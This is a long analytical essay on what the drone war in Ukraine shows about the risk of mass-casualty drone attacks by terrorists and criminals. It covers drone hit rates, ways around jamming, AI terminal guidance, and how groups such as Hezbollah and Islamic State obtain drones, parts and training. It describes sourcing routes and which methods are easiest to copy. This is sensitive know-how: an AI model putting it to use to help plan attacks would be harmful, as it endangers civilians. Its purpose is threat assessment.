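# What Ukraine's drone war implies for mass-casualty drone attacks by terrorists and criminals

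## What small attack drones have achieved in Ukraine

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. Armies flew large, expensive ones for decades before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Since then, both sides have relied instead on small, cheap drones, many of them adapted from hobby or consumer models. By 2025 these were causing most of Russia's battlefield losses. Analysts disagree about how much of this terrorists and criminals can copy, and whether it would let them carry out a mass-casualty attack, one that kills or injures many people at once. The war is the best evidence of what such drones can do, but it is easy to misread because the drones have been very destructive in total even though individual drones are quite unreliable.

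### The main types, and what jamming does to them

A consumer quadcopter is a four-rotor camera drone of the kind photographers buy. Satellite navigation helps it hover in place while the pilot watches its video on a handheld screen. Soldiers use it mostly to find the enemy and correct artillery fire, though some crews also drop small munitions from it.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, fast drone that a pilot flies through its camera, often wearing video goggles. In Ukraine it usually attacks by crashing into the target, and the pilot normally steers it all the way. Jack Watling's *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (2025), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, points out that steering this way requires a link with almost no delay and that pilots have to stay in one place while they fly, so the enemy can find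 and strike them.

One-way attack drones are much larger and fly much further. The best known is the Shahed-136, an Iranian design that Russia launches under the name Geran-2. It normally steers itself along a route that its crew set before launch, using satellite navigation and onboard instruments, and the strike destroys it.

All of these depend on radio signals to some degree, which makes them vulnerable to electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to detect, block or deceive an enemy's equipment. Its crudest form is jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the signal that the drone needs. A jammed FPV drone stops receiving its pilot's commands, or the pilot's picture breaks up. A one-way attack drone may have no link to a pilot, but jamming its satellite navigation can still send it off course. Jammers also interfere with friendly drones and radios, and Watling found Ukrainian units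 having to coordinate their jamming platoon by platoon. Both armies have looked for ways round jamming, including fibre-optic cables and automatic guidance.

### From crowdfunding to millions a year

Both sides had tested small military drones for years before 2022 and at first used them as improvised substitutes for artillery and airpower, according to the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body. *The Impact of Drones on the Battlefield*, Tsiporah Fried's paper for the Hudson Institute in Washington, describes how Ukraine's Army of Drones programme used crowdfunding in 2022 to supply drones to individual companies, units of roughly a hundred soldiers, and trained thousands of operators. Operators used the drones mainly for reconnaissance and adjusting artillery fire. Russia started more slowly, then built its own networks. FPV drones grew steadily more important from 2023,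 and Fried later put total use at an estimated 10,000 drones a day.

President Volodymyr Zelensky's figures for 2024 were more than 2 million FPV drones and 100,000 long-range one-way attack drones, and Ukrainian industry's target for 2025 was 4.5 million drones of all kinds. The claims for 2026 conflict. In June a senior defence ministry official said that four million drones a year was not close to enough (Korshak, 2026, *Ukrainian Military Calls on NATO Allies to Help*). Six weeks later Zelensky put output at 10 million a year and the target at 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In November RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reported an estimate of 8–9 million FPV drones for the year. Some of these figures may be for factory capacity and others for army purchases, but output is clearly rising.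 *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reported that deliveries had reached almost 3.7 times those of the same period in 2025, which is a rise of about 270%, not the 370% in the headline.

### How often the drones hit

Watling and Nick Reynolds's *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (RUSI, February 2025) gives the most useful figures on what small attack drones achieve. It surveys how both armies' tactics changed during 2024, so its figures are ranges for a long and varied front, not the results of a controlled trial. Small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian systems. Yet 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, and most of those that hit an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. Results against infantry were better.

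These findings are compatible. Drones can cause 60–70% of Russian losses even if 60–80% of the drones fail, as long as Ukraine launches enough of them.

If crews launch 100 FPV drones at armoured vehicles, RUSI's rates imply that about 20 reach their targets in bad conditions and 40 in good ones. Fewer than half of those destroy the vehicle they hit, so each destroyed vehicle takes more than ten launches in bad conditions and more than five in good ones. The number could be much higher, since "fewer than half" could mean a tenth. Some of the other hits damage vehicles, which also counts towards RUSI's 60–70%.

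Ukraine can tolerate such odds because its drones are cheap and numerous. Defense News (2025) compared a $500 drone with a $5 million tank, and at those prices twenty launches cost $10,000. If Ukrainian crews had flown all of 2024's 2 million FPV drones, between 400,000 and 800,000 would have reached a target, though the true figure must be lower because not every drone is launched.

Armoured vehicles have also become harder to destroy. Watling reported in October 2025 that a suitably modified vehicle could take 10–15 FPV hits and still be repairable. If the earlier arrival rates held, that many hits would require between 25 and 75 launches.

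The effect of small attack drones in Ukraine depends on mass production, large numbers of trained people, reconnaissance to find targets, and artillery and mines. Forces News (2026) cited Ukrainian intelligence that Russia had 80,000 soldiers in drone units at the start of the year and planned to have 165,000 by the end. Watling considers constant observation of the battlefield, more than any strike drone, the most transformative element of the war, and a single reconnaissance team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes. Artillery and mines force Russian troops to disperse and slow them down where FPV drones can hit them. Jamming, armour and prepared positions account for much of the drones' failure, so their rates of success and failure in Ukraine cannot be applied directly to attacks on civilians.

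### Whether it amounts to a revolution

Analysts were already debating whether drones had changed war itself before RUSI published those figures. Stacie Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024), a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield but had not produced a "revolution in military affairs", a change so deep that it makes older ways of fighting obsolete. According to the CNAS summary, people still piloted most of the drones, the drones were not broadly networked with one another, and their small size kept their effects local. Each side also copied or countered the other's innovations too quickly for either to gain a decisive edge. Pettyjohn did acknowledge, according to CNAS's announcement, that drones offered affordable capabilities at a new scale and made it hard to mass forces, achieve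 surprise or attack.

A trainer who had spent two years advising Ukraine's forces disagreed, replying in *The Unmanned Systems Fight in Ukraine* that the arrival of unmanned systems in the air, on land and at sea was "a revolution", without qualification. Much of the disagreement is over the word "revolution". Neither writer doubted that massing troops in the open had become very dangerous.

In the summer of 2025, Justin Bronk, an airpower specialist at RUSI, argued in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* that Western armies should not buy drones in place of artillery, aircraft and tanks. He accepted that small drones had become the main source of Russian losses. But he argued that Russia now had the most formidable counter-drone defences in the world, with jammers, netting and extra armour throughout its ground forces, and that only a small fraction of the drones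 Ukraine launched reached their targets. The more Ukraine relied on drones, the more Russia could concentrate on stopping them and on hunting their operators, whose casualties rose quickly that spring and summer.

Bronk also thought that Ukraine relied on drones as much because it was short of soldiers and ammunition as by choice. Many Ukrainian commanders still valued anti-tank missiles and artillery for stopping a breakthrough, because these respond faster and knock out vehicles more reliably. FPV drones were suited to slowly wearing down an enemy along a static front. Ukraine was still losing ground despite its skill with drones.

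### The evidence since late 2025

Watling's October 2025 study drew on visits to brigades at the front, observation of three assault units and two drone regiments, and statistics that Ukraine's forces compiled through the year. It supports much of Bronk's argument. FPV drones do not work in bad weather, carry too little explosive for many targets and are fairly easy to shoot down, and troops can protect a position against them fairly easily. Most of their kills were within 3 km either side of Ukraine's forward positions. Officers in the drone regiments told Watling that they used FPV drones very inefficiently because they lacked other weapons, and that their operators could see far more targets than they could hit.

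Watling also reports that Ukrainian analysts estimated drones had destroyed only about half as many Russian artillery pieces as officials publicly claimed, because crews recovered and repaired many of the guns drones had hit. Units that combined drones with artillery, jamming, armour and infantry did much better than the rest. They lost around 5–10% of their force in successful attacks, while units that did not use these methods together lost up to 50% in failed assaults, though these figures come from only two commanders.

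Besides killing soldiers and destroying vehicles, drones have made it harder to move near the front. Ukrainian reconnaissance detected only 23 Russian tanks within 70 km of the front between 1 and 24 August 2025, against 470 on the southern axis alone in May 2023, although Russia has since brought more of them back for deliberate attacks. RBC-Ukraine reported that Russian assault groups once numbered 30–50 people, whereas Watling found soldiers creeping forward in groups of two to five. The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) reported that the widening "kill zone", the belt in which drones threaten anything that moves, lengthens evacuations, which can make survivable wounds fatal.

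The fullest series of casualty figures for 2026 is Ukraine's official one. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives the defence ministry's count of 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between 1 January and 25 October, with every strike on video. The highest monthly count was 33,989, in March. In January, Oleksandr Syrskyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, wanted the country's drone forces to reach up to 50,000 a month by the end of the year.

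Estimates of the drones' share differ because they measure different things. The Kyiv Independent put it at around 80% of all battlefield casualties in 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence credits drones with about 90% of strikes on enemy targets. For the winter of 2025–26, the minister's figures, reported in NV's *Record-breaking 15,438 Russian UAVs downed as Ukraine's air defense efficiency surges*, attribute 88,898 of 92,475 verified personnel losses (96%) to drones. The 96% figure is almost certainly too high as a share of all losses, because requiring video for verification favours drones, which film their own attacks, over weapons such as mines, which do not. Crews also have an incentive to get their strikes verified. The ministry's *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026) explains that units earn points for each verified strike and exchange them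 for new equipment.

Dividing the drone count by total Russian losses doesn't settle the matter either, because the published loss figures differ widely. In *Ukraine Straddles Diverging Fronts*, Watling wrote in November 2026 of more than 35,000 casualties a month, in a passage about the fighting in Donbas, the eastern region where Russia is attacking hardest. Ukraine's General Staff counted 68,104 for that month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* (2026).

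According to the ministry's own figures, verified strikes of all kinds nearly doubled between January and June 2026, from about 105,800 a month to 200,218, while monthly casualties from drones fell from 29,572 to 27,072. Crews may have aimed more often at vehicles, equipment and other drones, hits on which also count, or Russian soldiers may have become harder to catch in the open.

Drones' results still depend heavily on the weather. Vivdych (2026) reported in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the drone forces' daily tally of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437 on 13 November, when Russian troops attacked under fog. Drones are not the only reason Russian losses are so high. Officers of Ukraine's 1st Azov Corps told Rushton (2026), for *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, that Russian commanders with fixed deadlines cannot call off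 failing attacks.

One of Bronk's arguments is out of date, because Ukraine is no longer steadily losing. Watling judged in November that it was gaining the advantage at the front and that Russia was losing more soldiers than it recruited. Drones are probably part of the reason. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine gains advantage on battlefield thanks to drones* (2026), the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, counted 41 Ukrainian medium-range strikes in January 2026 and 115 in March, and thought that the campaign had slowed Russian advances. But Watling also credits Ukraine's growing ability to combine different arms, and wants its drone and ground forces to work together more closely, which is similar to what Bronk was asking for.

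Behind the front, the balance is worse for Ukraine. Russia has added jet-powered one-way attack drones that outpaced Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones (Robert Tollast, RUSI, *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*). By 6 December Ukraine was shooting down 80% of them, according to its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). He called the remaining 20% "a bloody awful situation".

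## How drones keep working when they are jammed

Some of the methods that Russia and Ukraine use against jamming make the radio link harder to jam. For example, after Russia lost access to the Starlink satellite network in 2026, it turned to mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay the signal to one another, according to The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. Two other methods are fibre-optic cable, which replaces the radio link, and automatic terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight after the link is lost. Jamming is also a common defence outside war zones, so it matters how easily people other than soldiers could use either method.

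### Flying on a cable

A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of fibre about as thin as a human hair, which unwinds as it flies. The pilot's commands and the camera's picture travel along the fibre as light, so there is no radio link to jam. Hills or buildings that would cut off a radio signal do not interrupt the picture either.

Armies have used wire-guided weapons for decades, and *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Kateryna Stepanenko, Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes the fibre-optic drone as not particularly sophisticated. Its simplicity helped Russia produce it in large numbers, and from mid-2024 it caused Ukrainian forces serious new problems.

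The cable limits how far and how freely the drone can fly. The spool adds weight, and the cable can snag or break. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) reported in January that fibre-optic drones in most units typically worked at 15–25 km, though one crew was learning to fly them 40–50 km. Supply along the front was still uneven.

Fibre-optic cable has also become expensive. According to 404 Media's *War and data centers are driving up the cost of fiber optic*, the price of Chinese fibre rose from $2.33 a kilometre in 2025 to $5.83 in 2026 because of demand from data centres and several wars. At the later price, the fibre for a 20 km flight costs about $117. The Kyiv Independent reported a much steeper rise for a 50 km spool, from around $300 to around $2,500. At the time, a radio-controlled FPV drone could cost as little as $350. The spool prices are probably for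 a finished product and the others for bare fibre, which would explain some of the difference.

Ukraine has nevertheless greatly increased its use of fibre-optic drones. Its Defence Procurement Agency supplied 374,000 of them in 2025 and more than 92% of that number again by April 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). In September, Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that fibre-optic drones made up 70% of the drones the National Guard was using, up from about a fifth.

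That 70% is unlikely to hold for Ukraine's forces as a whole. The Kyiv Independent wrote in mid-2026 that Ukraine relied on cable far less than Russia did. If the agency's deliveries continued at the pace set early in the year, they would total a little over a million in 2026, about an eighth of the 8–9 million FPV drones RBC-Ukraine estimated for the year. The real share is probably higher, because units also buy drones through an online marketplace, from their own budgets and with soldiers' money.

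Russia and Ukraine both depend on China for most of their optical fibre. 404 Media cites an estimate that together they use 50–60 million km a year, which would be enough for 2–4 million drones at 15–25 km each.

### Letting software finish the attack

Automatic terminal guidance relies on machine vision, software that recognises or follows objects in a camera image. Usually the pilot flies the drone towards the target by radio, selects the target on the screen and hands over control. The software then finds the same object in each frame of video and steers towards it. The drone carries on if jamming cuts the link after the handover, but this kind of guidance does not help on its own if the link is lost before the pilot has found a target.

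In this case, a person chooses the target and the software only follows it. A drone that chooses its own target needs software that can search an area and tell a tank from a tractor or a decoy without a person to correct its mistakes. The US Defense Department uses the term "autonomous weapon system" only for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention.

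Coordinating a swarm is a separate problem, because the drones have to share information and divide up the work without a person directing each one. A hundred drones flying at once are not a swarm if each is following the target its own pilot chose.

Long-range drones also need to find their way when jamming blocks satellite navigation. According to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), Ukrainian drones do this by comparing camera images of roads, rivers and other landmarks with stored satellite pictures. This method locates the drone, but somebody still has to choose its target.

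### What analysts found in 2025

When ISW published Stepanenko's study on 2 June 2025, neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI-equipped drones at scale. Russia began putting machine vision on the Lancet-3, a winged attack drone, in the second half of 2023, but the automatic target lock reportedly had glitches. Video from January 2024 showed one Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last minute into a pile of debris.

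Ukrainian developers had similar trouble. In May 2025, one manufacturer who had tested machine-vision drones for almost two years called the technology "raw". It usually worked on winged drones flying longer distances, but crews had difficulty getting quadcopters close enough to a target. The software also struggled to follow moving targets, and FPV cameras could not recognise targets 500 metres away.

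Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones instead. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's artificial intelligence committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had concentrated on automatic targeting while Russia took the simpler approach of using cable, which proved far more effective.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) from earlier in 2025, was much more favourable to automatic guidance. It estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, so a crew could often achieve with one or two drones what had previously taken eight or nine.

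The stated basis for the 70–80% is that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the figures were correct. This is informed opinion, some of it from an industry that sells the technology, and much weaker evidence than a trial or strike records. Few AI-enhanced drones were in use. Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them in 2024, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

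The size of the gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that most small FPV missions succeeded only 10–15% of the time, but that highly skilled pilots managed 30–50%. For those pilots, a rate of 70–80% would be 1.4 to 2.7 times higher, less than the "three to four times" in CSIS's key findings. RUSI's higher estimate of how many drones arrive would also reduce the average gain. A mission counts as a success if the drone hits any part of a tank or trench, even if a hit elsewhere on it would do more damage.

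CSIS and ISW could both be right if crews mostly used automatic guidance where it worked best. Bondar also reported problems with bad weather, camouflage and fast-moving targets, and concluded that full autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield.

### Automatic guidance since then

ISW's finding about scale is now out of date. The defence journalist David Axe reports in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) that AI targeting came into large-scale use in 2025 on short-range FPV drones and in 2026 on the winged drones that strike supply routes behind the front. He considers the problem of jamming largely solved.

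The winged drones have the clearest results. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, cites 130 strikes by these drones on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026 and finds that Russian electronic warfare had failed to keep pace. One of the drones, the American-developed Hornet, costs around $5,000 and can fly up to 200 km, according to the Kyiv Independent. The manufacturer in ISW's study had already found that automatic guidance worked better on winged drones than on quadcopters. However, calculating a hit rate would require knowing how many drones Ukraine launched.

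When CSIS studied the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine used against Russian oil refineries, operators still controlled its final approach mainly by hand. By June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry was describing long-range drones that switched to automatic control for the final approach, Euromaidan Press reported.

According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*, units use more than 70 systems with AI or machine vision to strike targets, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies make AI-enabled drones. The ministry aims to put the technology on every drone at the front, so evidently not all of them have it yet.

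The software's reliability is much less clear. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which appeared a few months before Axe's article, draws on interviews with more than a dozen developers, soldiers and analysts. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could spot. A programmer explained that detection quickly becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels across, and that good cameras, especially thermal ones, are expensive.

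The head of Lancelot Systems, a German company, was more confident and told Euromaidan Press that its model could identify Russian targets with over 80% certainty. On the screen he showed, this was a score that the software attached to each vehicle. The software can give a wrong identification a high score, so the score doesn't measure how often it picks out the right object in combat.

According to Ukraine's defence ministry, its Avengers software detects 70% of the enemy equipment that appears in the video streams of the country's battlefield command system. Missing the rest is tolerable when a person is also watching, but it matters much more if the software has to find the target alone.

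### Drones that choose targets, and swarms

The ministry says a human operator makes the final decision on what to attack. Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators also still had to determine the target, and that neither side had automatic decision-making.

More recent reporting suggests that Russia has moved beyond this. In *Ukraine Drone Brief*, Kryzhanivska (2026) summarises research by the Ukrainian organisations AIN and Molfar on the autonomously guided drones that struck Kyiv on 2 December. She writes that some Russian designs can now find, select and strike targets without an operator. This does not show that the drones that struck Kyiv chose their own targets, or that they would choose well. Analysts she cites think Russia is flying jet-powered drones by day, when they are less effective, partly to train and calibrate autonomous systems for later attacks.

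There is less evidence about swarms, and most of it is older. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert described a group of six Russian drones with wings of different colours, apparently so that they could recognise one another. Reportedly, Russia was launching 30–50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six, and they selected targets without an operator's approval. ISW regarded these launches as tests. CSIS found that Ukraine had run only small experiments and had not yet fielded drones that communicated, made decisions and adapted together.

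A large attack can look like a swarm even when the drones are not coordinating with each other. The Kyiv Independent reported that Russia launched 1,567 attack drones at Ukraine on 13 and 14 May 2026. An attack of that size can overwhelm air defences even if each drone follows its own route.

### Operation Spiderweb

The best-known attack to combine remote control with automatic guidance was Operation Spiderweb. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked military aircraft at several air bases with small drones launched from inside Russia. Pilots controlled the drones remotely, but Ukraine said AI found and struck the targets when drones lost their signal, according to Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. It is unclear how many of the hits depended on the AI.

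Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft. US officials told Reuters that week that they estimated about 20 aircraft were hit and about 10 destroyed. Even by the lower estimate, the loss was serious, because the targets included strategic bombers that Russia no longer builds.

These were favourable conditions for machine vision, because parked bombers are large, stationary and distinctive, and Ukraine knew in advance which types to expect. Russia later repainted aircraft and put tyres on them, which Stepanenko thought might confuse software comparing them with images of unaltered aircraft.

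The SBU, a national intelligence service, ran Operation Spiderweb, and Zelensky said it took more than a year and a half to prepare. The SBU had to gather information on the bases and move people and equipment around a hostile country without being caught. Ukraine's ordinary long-range strikes also need substantial support. One Lyutyi operator told CSIS that he usually received a 15–20 page plan for each mission from analysts he had never met. Terrorists would lack most of this support, so they might not be able to repeat Spiderweb.

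### What each method demands of its user

A fibre-optic drone needs suitable hardware and a trained pilot, but nobody has to collect data or train software, and the cable works the same way whatever the target. This makes such drones comparatively easy to copy, and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, has already used them. But the pilot still has to fly the whole way by hand and stay within a cable's length of the target.

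Automatic guidance takes much of the skill out of flying. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Developers face most of the difficulty, because they have to make the software work in snow, in poor light and against disguised targets. They also have to adapt it to each type of drone, which took several weeks to a month for one Ukrainian company's ready-made kit.

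Ukraine has unusually good data for this, and a small group could not collect anything similar. By 2024 Ukraine had collected 228 years of drone footage, according to Forces News. Its defence ministry gives approved companies access to 5 million labelled battlefield frames.

A terrorist or criminal group might not need to develop software from scratch if it only wanted a drone to follow an object that a person had picked out. The American company Skydio sold consumer drones that could track athletes years before the war, and Ukrainian developers save time and money by building on freely available machine-vision software. Software that recognises and chooses its own targets requires much more data and testing.

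The most direct way around these difficulties is to get a finished system from someone else. CSIS reports that an enemy can replicate a drone's hardware within weeks, so Ukrainian companies encrypt the software to make it harder to copy. One widely used guidance system will not lock on to a target unless the crew has entered a PIN before the flight.

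## How the tactics and parts reach armed groups and criminals

A group that cannot develop its own drones may be able to buy them, copy them from public footage, get them from a friendly state or learn from people who have flown them in combat. In March 2025, two terrorism researchers writing for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center (CTC) forecast that the war in Ukraine would set off a new wave of terrorist drone use. That forecast can now be partly tested, but nearly all the evidence comes from groups fighting their own wars.

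### A forecast of sudden change

The CTC researchers think terrorist drone use has followed a pattern that evolutionary biologists call punctuated equilibrium, in which species stay much the same for long periods and then change quickly. From the 1990s to 2014, groups experimented with drones but achieved little. Islamic State made rapid progress between 2014 and 2018, and until 2024 most other groups copied its methods without going much further. The researchers expect the war in Ukraine to end this period of slow change by altering the scale, speed and range of attacks.

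The researchers define scale as how many drones a group can obtain and how many it can use, at once or over a campaign. Speed covers how fast a drone flies and how quickly its users can find a target and act. Range is both the distance a drone can travel and the distance from which a pilot can control it. The researchers judge an advance in any of the three by how much it could add to an attack's impact and chance of surprise.

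Falling prices and easier use help with all of these. Cheaper drones let a group buy more and afford to lose most of them, and drones that are easier to fly let it train more pilots. Before the war, fast FPV drones were used mainly for racing and filming. The researchers point out that someone with limited training can now control a commercial drone at over 80 miles (130 km) an hour. Consumer drones also fly further than they did a decade ago. One of Ukraine's simpler long-range drones cost about $15,000–26,000 in 2023. With automatic navigation, a long flight no longer needs a skilled pilot throughout.

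Hitting a target with a fast drone is much harder than getting one. Most of the FPV drones in RUSI's study never reached their targets, even though Ukraine has far more trained pilots than any terrorist group.

### Islamic State as the precedent

Islamic State is the researchers' main evidence that a group can advance quickly with commercial technology and no state sponsor. It first used consumer drones to scout and film, including before it captured Tabqa air base in Syria in August 2014. Later it used them to drop small munitions, correct artillery fire and guide the drivers of car bombs through Mosul. At its peak it carried out at least 60–100 drone bombings a month in Iraq and Syria. General Raymond Thomas, then head of US Special Operations Command, said Islamic State flew 70 drones in 24 hours during the battle for Mosul in early 2017, with 12 overhead at one point.

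Islamic State needed a large organisation to run its drone programme. It put a single body in charge, standardised the munitions and trained the operators. One part of its supply network bought from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries, and a front company handled more than $500,000 of drone-related transactions in the first half of 2016. The group also held Mosul, with its factories and universities. The precedent is therefore most relevant to groups with money and territory.

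Islamic State's drone programme also makes it harder to tell what later groups learned from Ukraine. Islamic State was dropping munitions from quadcopters years before the Russian and Ukrainian armies did so on a large scale, so a group that does this today may have learned it from Islamic State. FPV attacks are stronger evidence that a group learned from Ukraine, and the use of fibre-optic drones is stronger still, because both became common weapons in that war.

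### Buying drones and parts

Commercial supply is the best-documented channel, and even military drones depend on it. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that traces weapons, examined four Iranian drones recovered in Ukraine and documented 495 components from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. American companies had made 82% of the components.

Non-state groups use the same markets. In October 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned companies in China for helping the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, get parts for drones and missiles. A UN report from July 2024 found that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, was buying drones online and having commercial couriers deliver them.

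Much less is known about the suppliers in West Africa. Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026) could not determine where insurgents got their drones when reporting *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* for Reuters. Experts told them the groups bought commercial models, which smugglers then took into the desert.

The war has helped push up the price of optical fibre, but a small group needs far less of it than an army does.

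### Watching and copying

Russia and Ukraine both publish videos of their strikes, and FPV hobbyists were sharing flying advice long before the war. The CTC researchers cite jihadist and far-right networks that exchanged information about drone tactics in Ukraine, and Islamic State networks that discussed FPV drones on Telegram. These exchanges are good evidence of interest, but it is much harder to show that watching a video led to an attack.

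Accounts differ on how Hezbollah learned its drone tactics. Gulf News' *From commercial parts to battlefield edge* quotes Israel's Alma Research and Education Center, which states as fact that Hezbollah learned from the Russia–Ukraine war that cheap drones in large numbers could get past advanced defences. *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (Stracquadanio, 2026) quotes Samuel Bendett, an analyst at the US-based Center for Naval Analyses, as saying of Hezbollah's work with FPV drones that "they're learning themselves". Both could be right. Public footage would have shown Hezbollah that fibre-optic drones work under jamming, but its pilots still had to learn to fly them without damaging the cable. Another analyst told Stracquadanio that simulators have made that training much shorter.

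### Help from states

State sponsors have done the most to extend the range of armed groups' drones. The CTC researchers credit Iran with most of the Houthis' progress since 2018, when nearly every other group was still using Islamic State's methods. In February 2024 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the Houthis' version of the Shahed-136 could fly 2,500 km. No group without a state sponsor has demonstrated a similar range.

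Ukraine has reportedly been a sponsor too. The Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported in December 2024 that Ukrainian intelligence had supplied about 150 FPV drones and 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that had just led the overthrow of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, an ally of Russia. HTS already ran most of Idlib province and had its own drone unit and workshops, so Ukrainian help cannot explain its whole programme. By Fried's estimate, Ukraine uses 150 drones in less than half an hour, and the operators' advice may well have helped HTS more than the drones did.

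Mohamed Elmaouloud Ramadane, a spokesman for the separatists in Mali now known as the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), told Corey-Boulet and colleagues at Reuters that Ukrainians had trained the group to use drones during a 30-day course outside the country in 2023. About ten months later, in July 2024, the group's drone unit used one-way attack drones for the first time, against Malian and Russian forces at Tinzaouaten. Ukraine's foreign ministry denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region, and Reuters could not determine who the trainers were. Still, a named official of the group described the training on the record, which is stronger evidence than a similarity between two groups' tactics.

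Claims that Russia helped Hezbollah and Hamas use drones are mostly conjecture. Bendett thought Iran had probably received Russian training on some small drones and could have passed that training on to Hezbollah. IntelliNews' *Israel's buffer zone in Lebanon won't stop Hezbollah's fibre optic drones* argues that Russia had the technology and a motive to transfer it through Iran, but accepts that Hezbollah could be making the drones itself. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, Kyrylo Budanov, then Ukraine's military intelligence chief, suggested that its use of drones pointed to Russian involvement because it resembled Russian tactics. But Hamas could have copied those tactics from videos, and Budanov had an obvious interest in blaming Russia.

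Armed groups can also pass on what their sponsors give them. US intelligence assessed in June 2024 that the Houthis were discussing supplying weapons to al-Shabaab. Later reports of actual cooperation vary in reliability, and the claim that Houthi engineers went to Somalia remains unverified.

### People who have fought with drones

An experienced pilot can watch a beginner fly and correct mistakes, which a video cannot do. Islamic State has used in-person training without any known help from Ukraine. UN experts reported in 2025 that it had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to share drone skills with its affiliates in West Africa.

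The end of the war in Ukraine would release many more trained people. If one in a thousand of the 165,000 soldiers Russia wanted in its drone units later worked for an armed group or a cartel, that would be 165 people. This is the reasoning behind the warnings about demobilised soldiers in 2026. The risk is plausible, but nobody knows what the actual proportion would be. The reported transfers to HTS and the FLA happened during the war and apparently served Ukraine's interests, so they are weak evidence of what unemployed veterans would do.

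### Hezbollah in Lebanon

Hezbollah is the clearest case of a non-state group adopting a weapon that the war in Ukraine made common. It was already using some FPV drones in late 2023, according to *Hezbollah Uses First Person View Drones Againt Israel*, a study by the Israeli research centre ITIC. Hezbollah released its first video of a fibre-optic drone attack in late March 2026, during a new war with Israel. By August, fibre-optic drones were the group's main weapon against Israeli troops, according to *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* (Crissy, 2026).

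ITIC counted more than 70 explosive-drone attacks claimed by Hezbollah between 22 March and 2 May. That is about 50 a month, not far below the lower figure for Islamic State at its peak. The count comes from Hezbollah's announcements, which also serve as propaganda, and does not separate fibre-optic drones from the rest.

How the technology reached Hezbollah is less certain. ITIC cites media reports that the group drew on its own experience in Syria, Iranian technology, and the methods of the Russian and Ukrainian armies. The reports also describe workshops in southern Lebanon and the Beqaa Valley that assemble drones from commercial products for $300–400 each. Unnamed sources claimed that Lebanese forces had seized a shipment of 5,000 drones in June 2025 and that dozens of other shipments had got through. If so, Hezbollah was buying on a scale that few other groups could afford.

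Hezbollah has Iran's backing and enough freedom in parts of Lebanon to run workshops. It chose cheap, locally assembled drones partly because Assad's fall disrupted its supply line through Syria. HTS, which led the overthrow of Assad and had reportedly received Ukrainian help, may therefore have indirectly encouraged Hezbollah to adopt a Ukrainian-style weapon.

ISW's *Hezbollah’s FPV Drones Pose an Acute Challenge to Israel* (2026) judged at the end of August that the threat was "limited for now" but likely to feature in future campaigns. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Fortifies Defenses Against ‘Swarms of Hezbollah Drones’* (2026) reported that by November Israel was reinforcing its positions against possible attacks by dozens or even hundreds of drones. Some observers suspected that Israel was preparing for its own offensive, so the fortifications are weak evidence of what Hezbollah can do.

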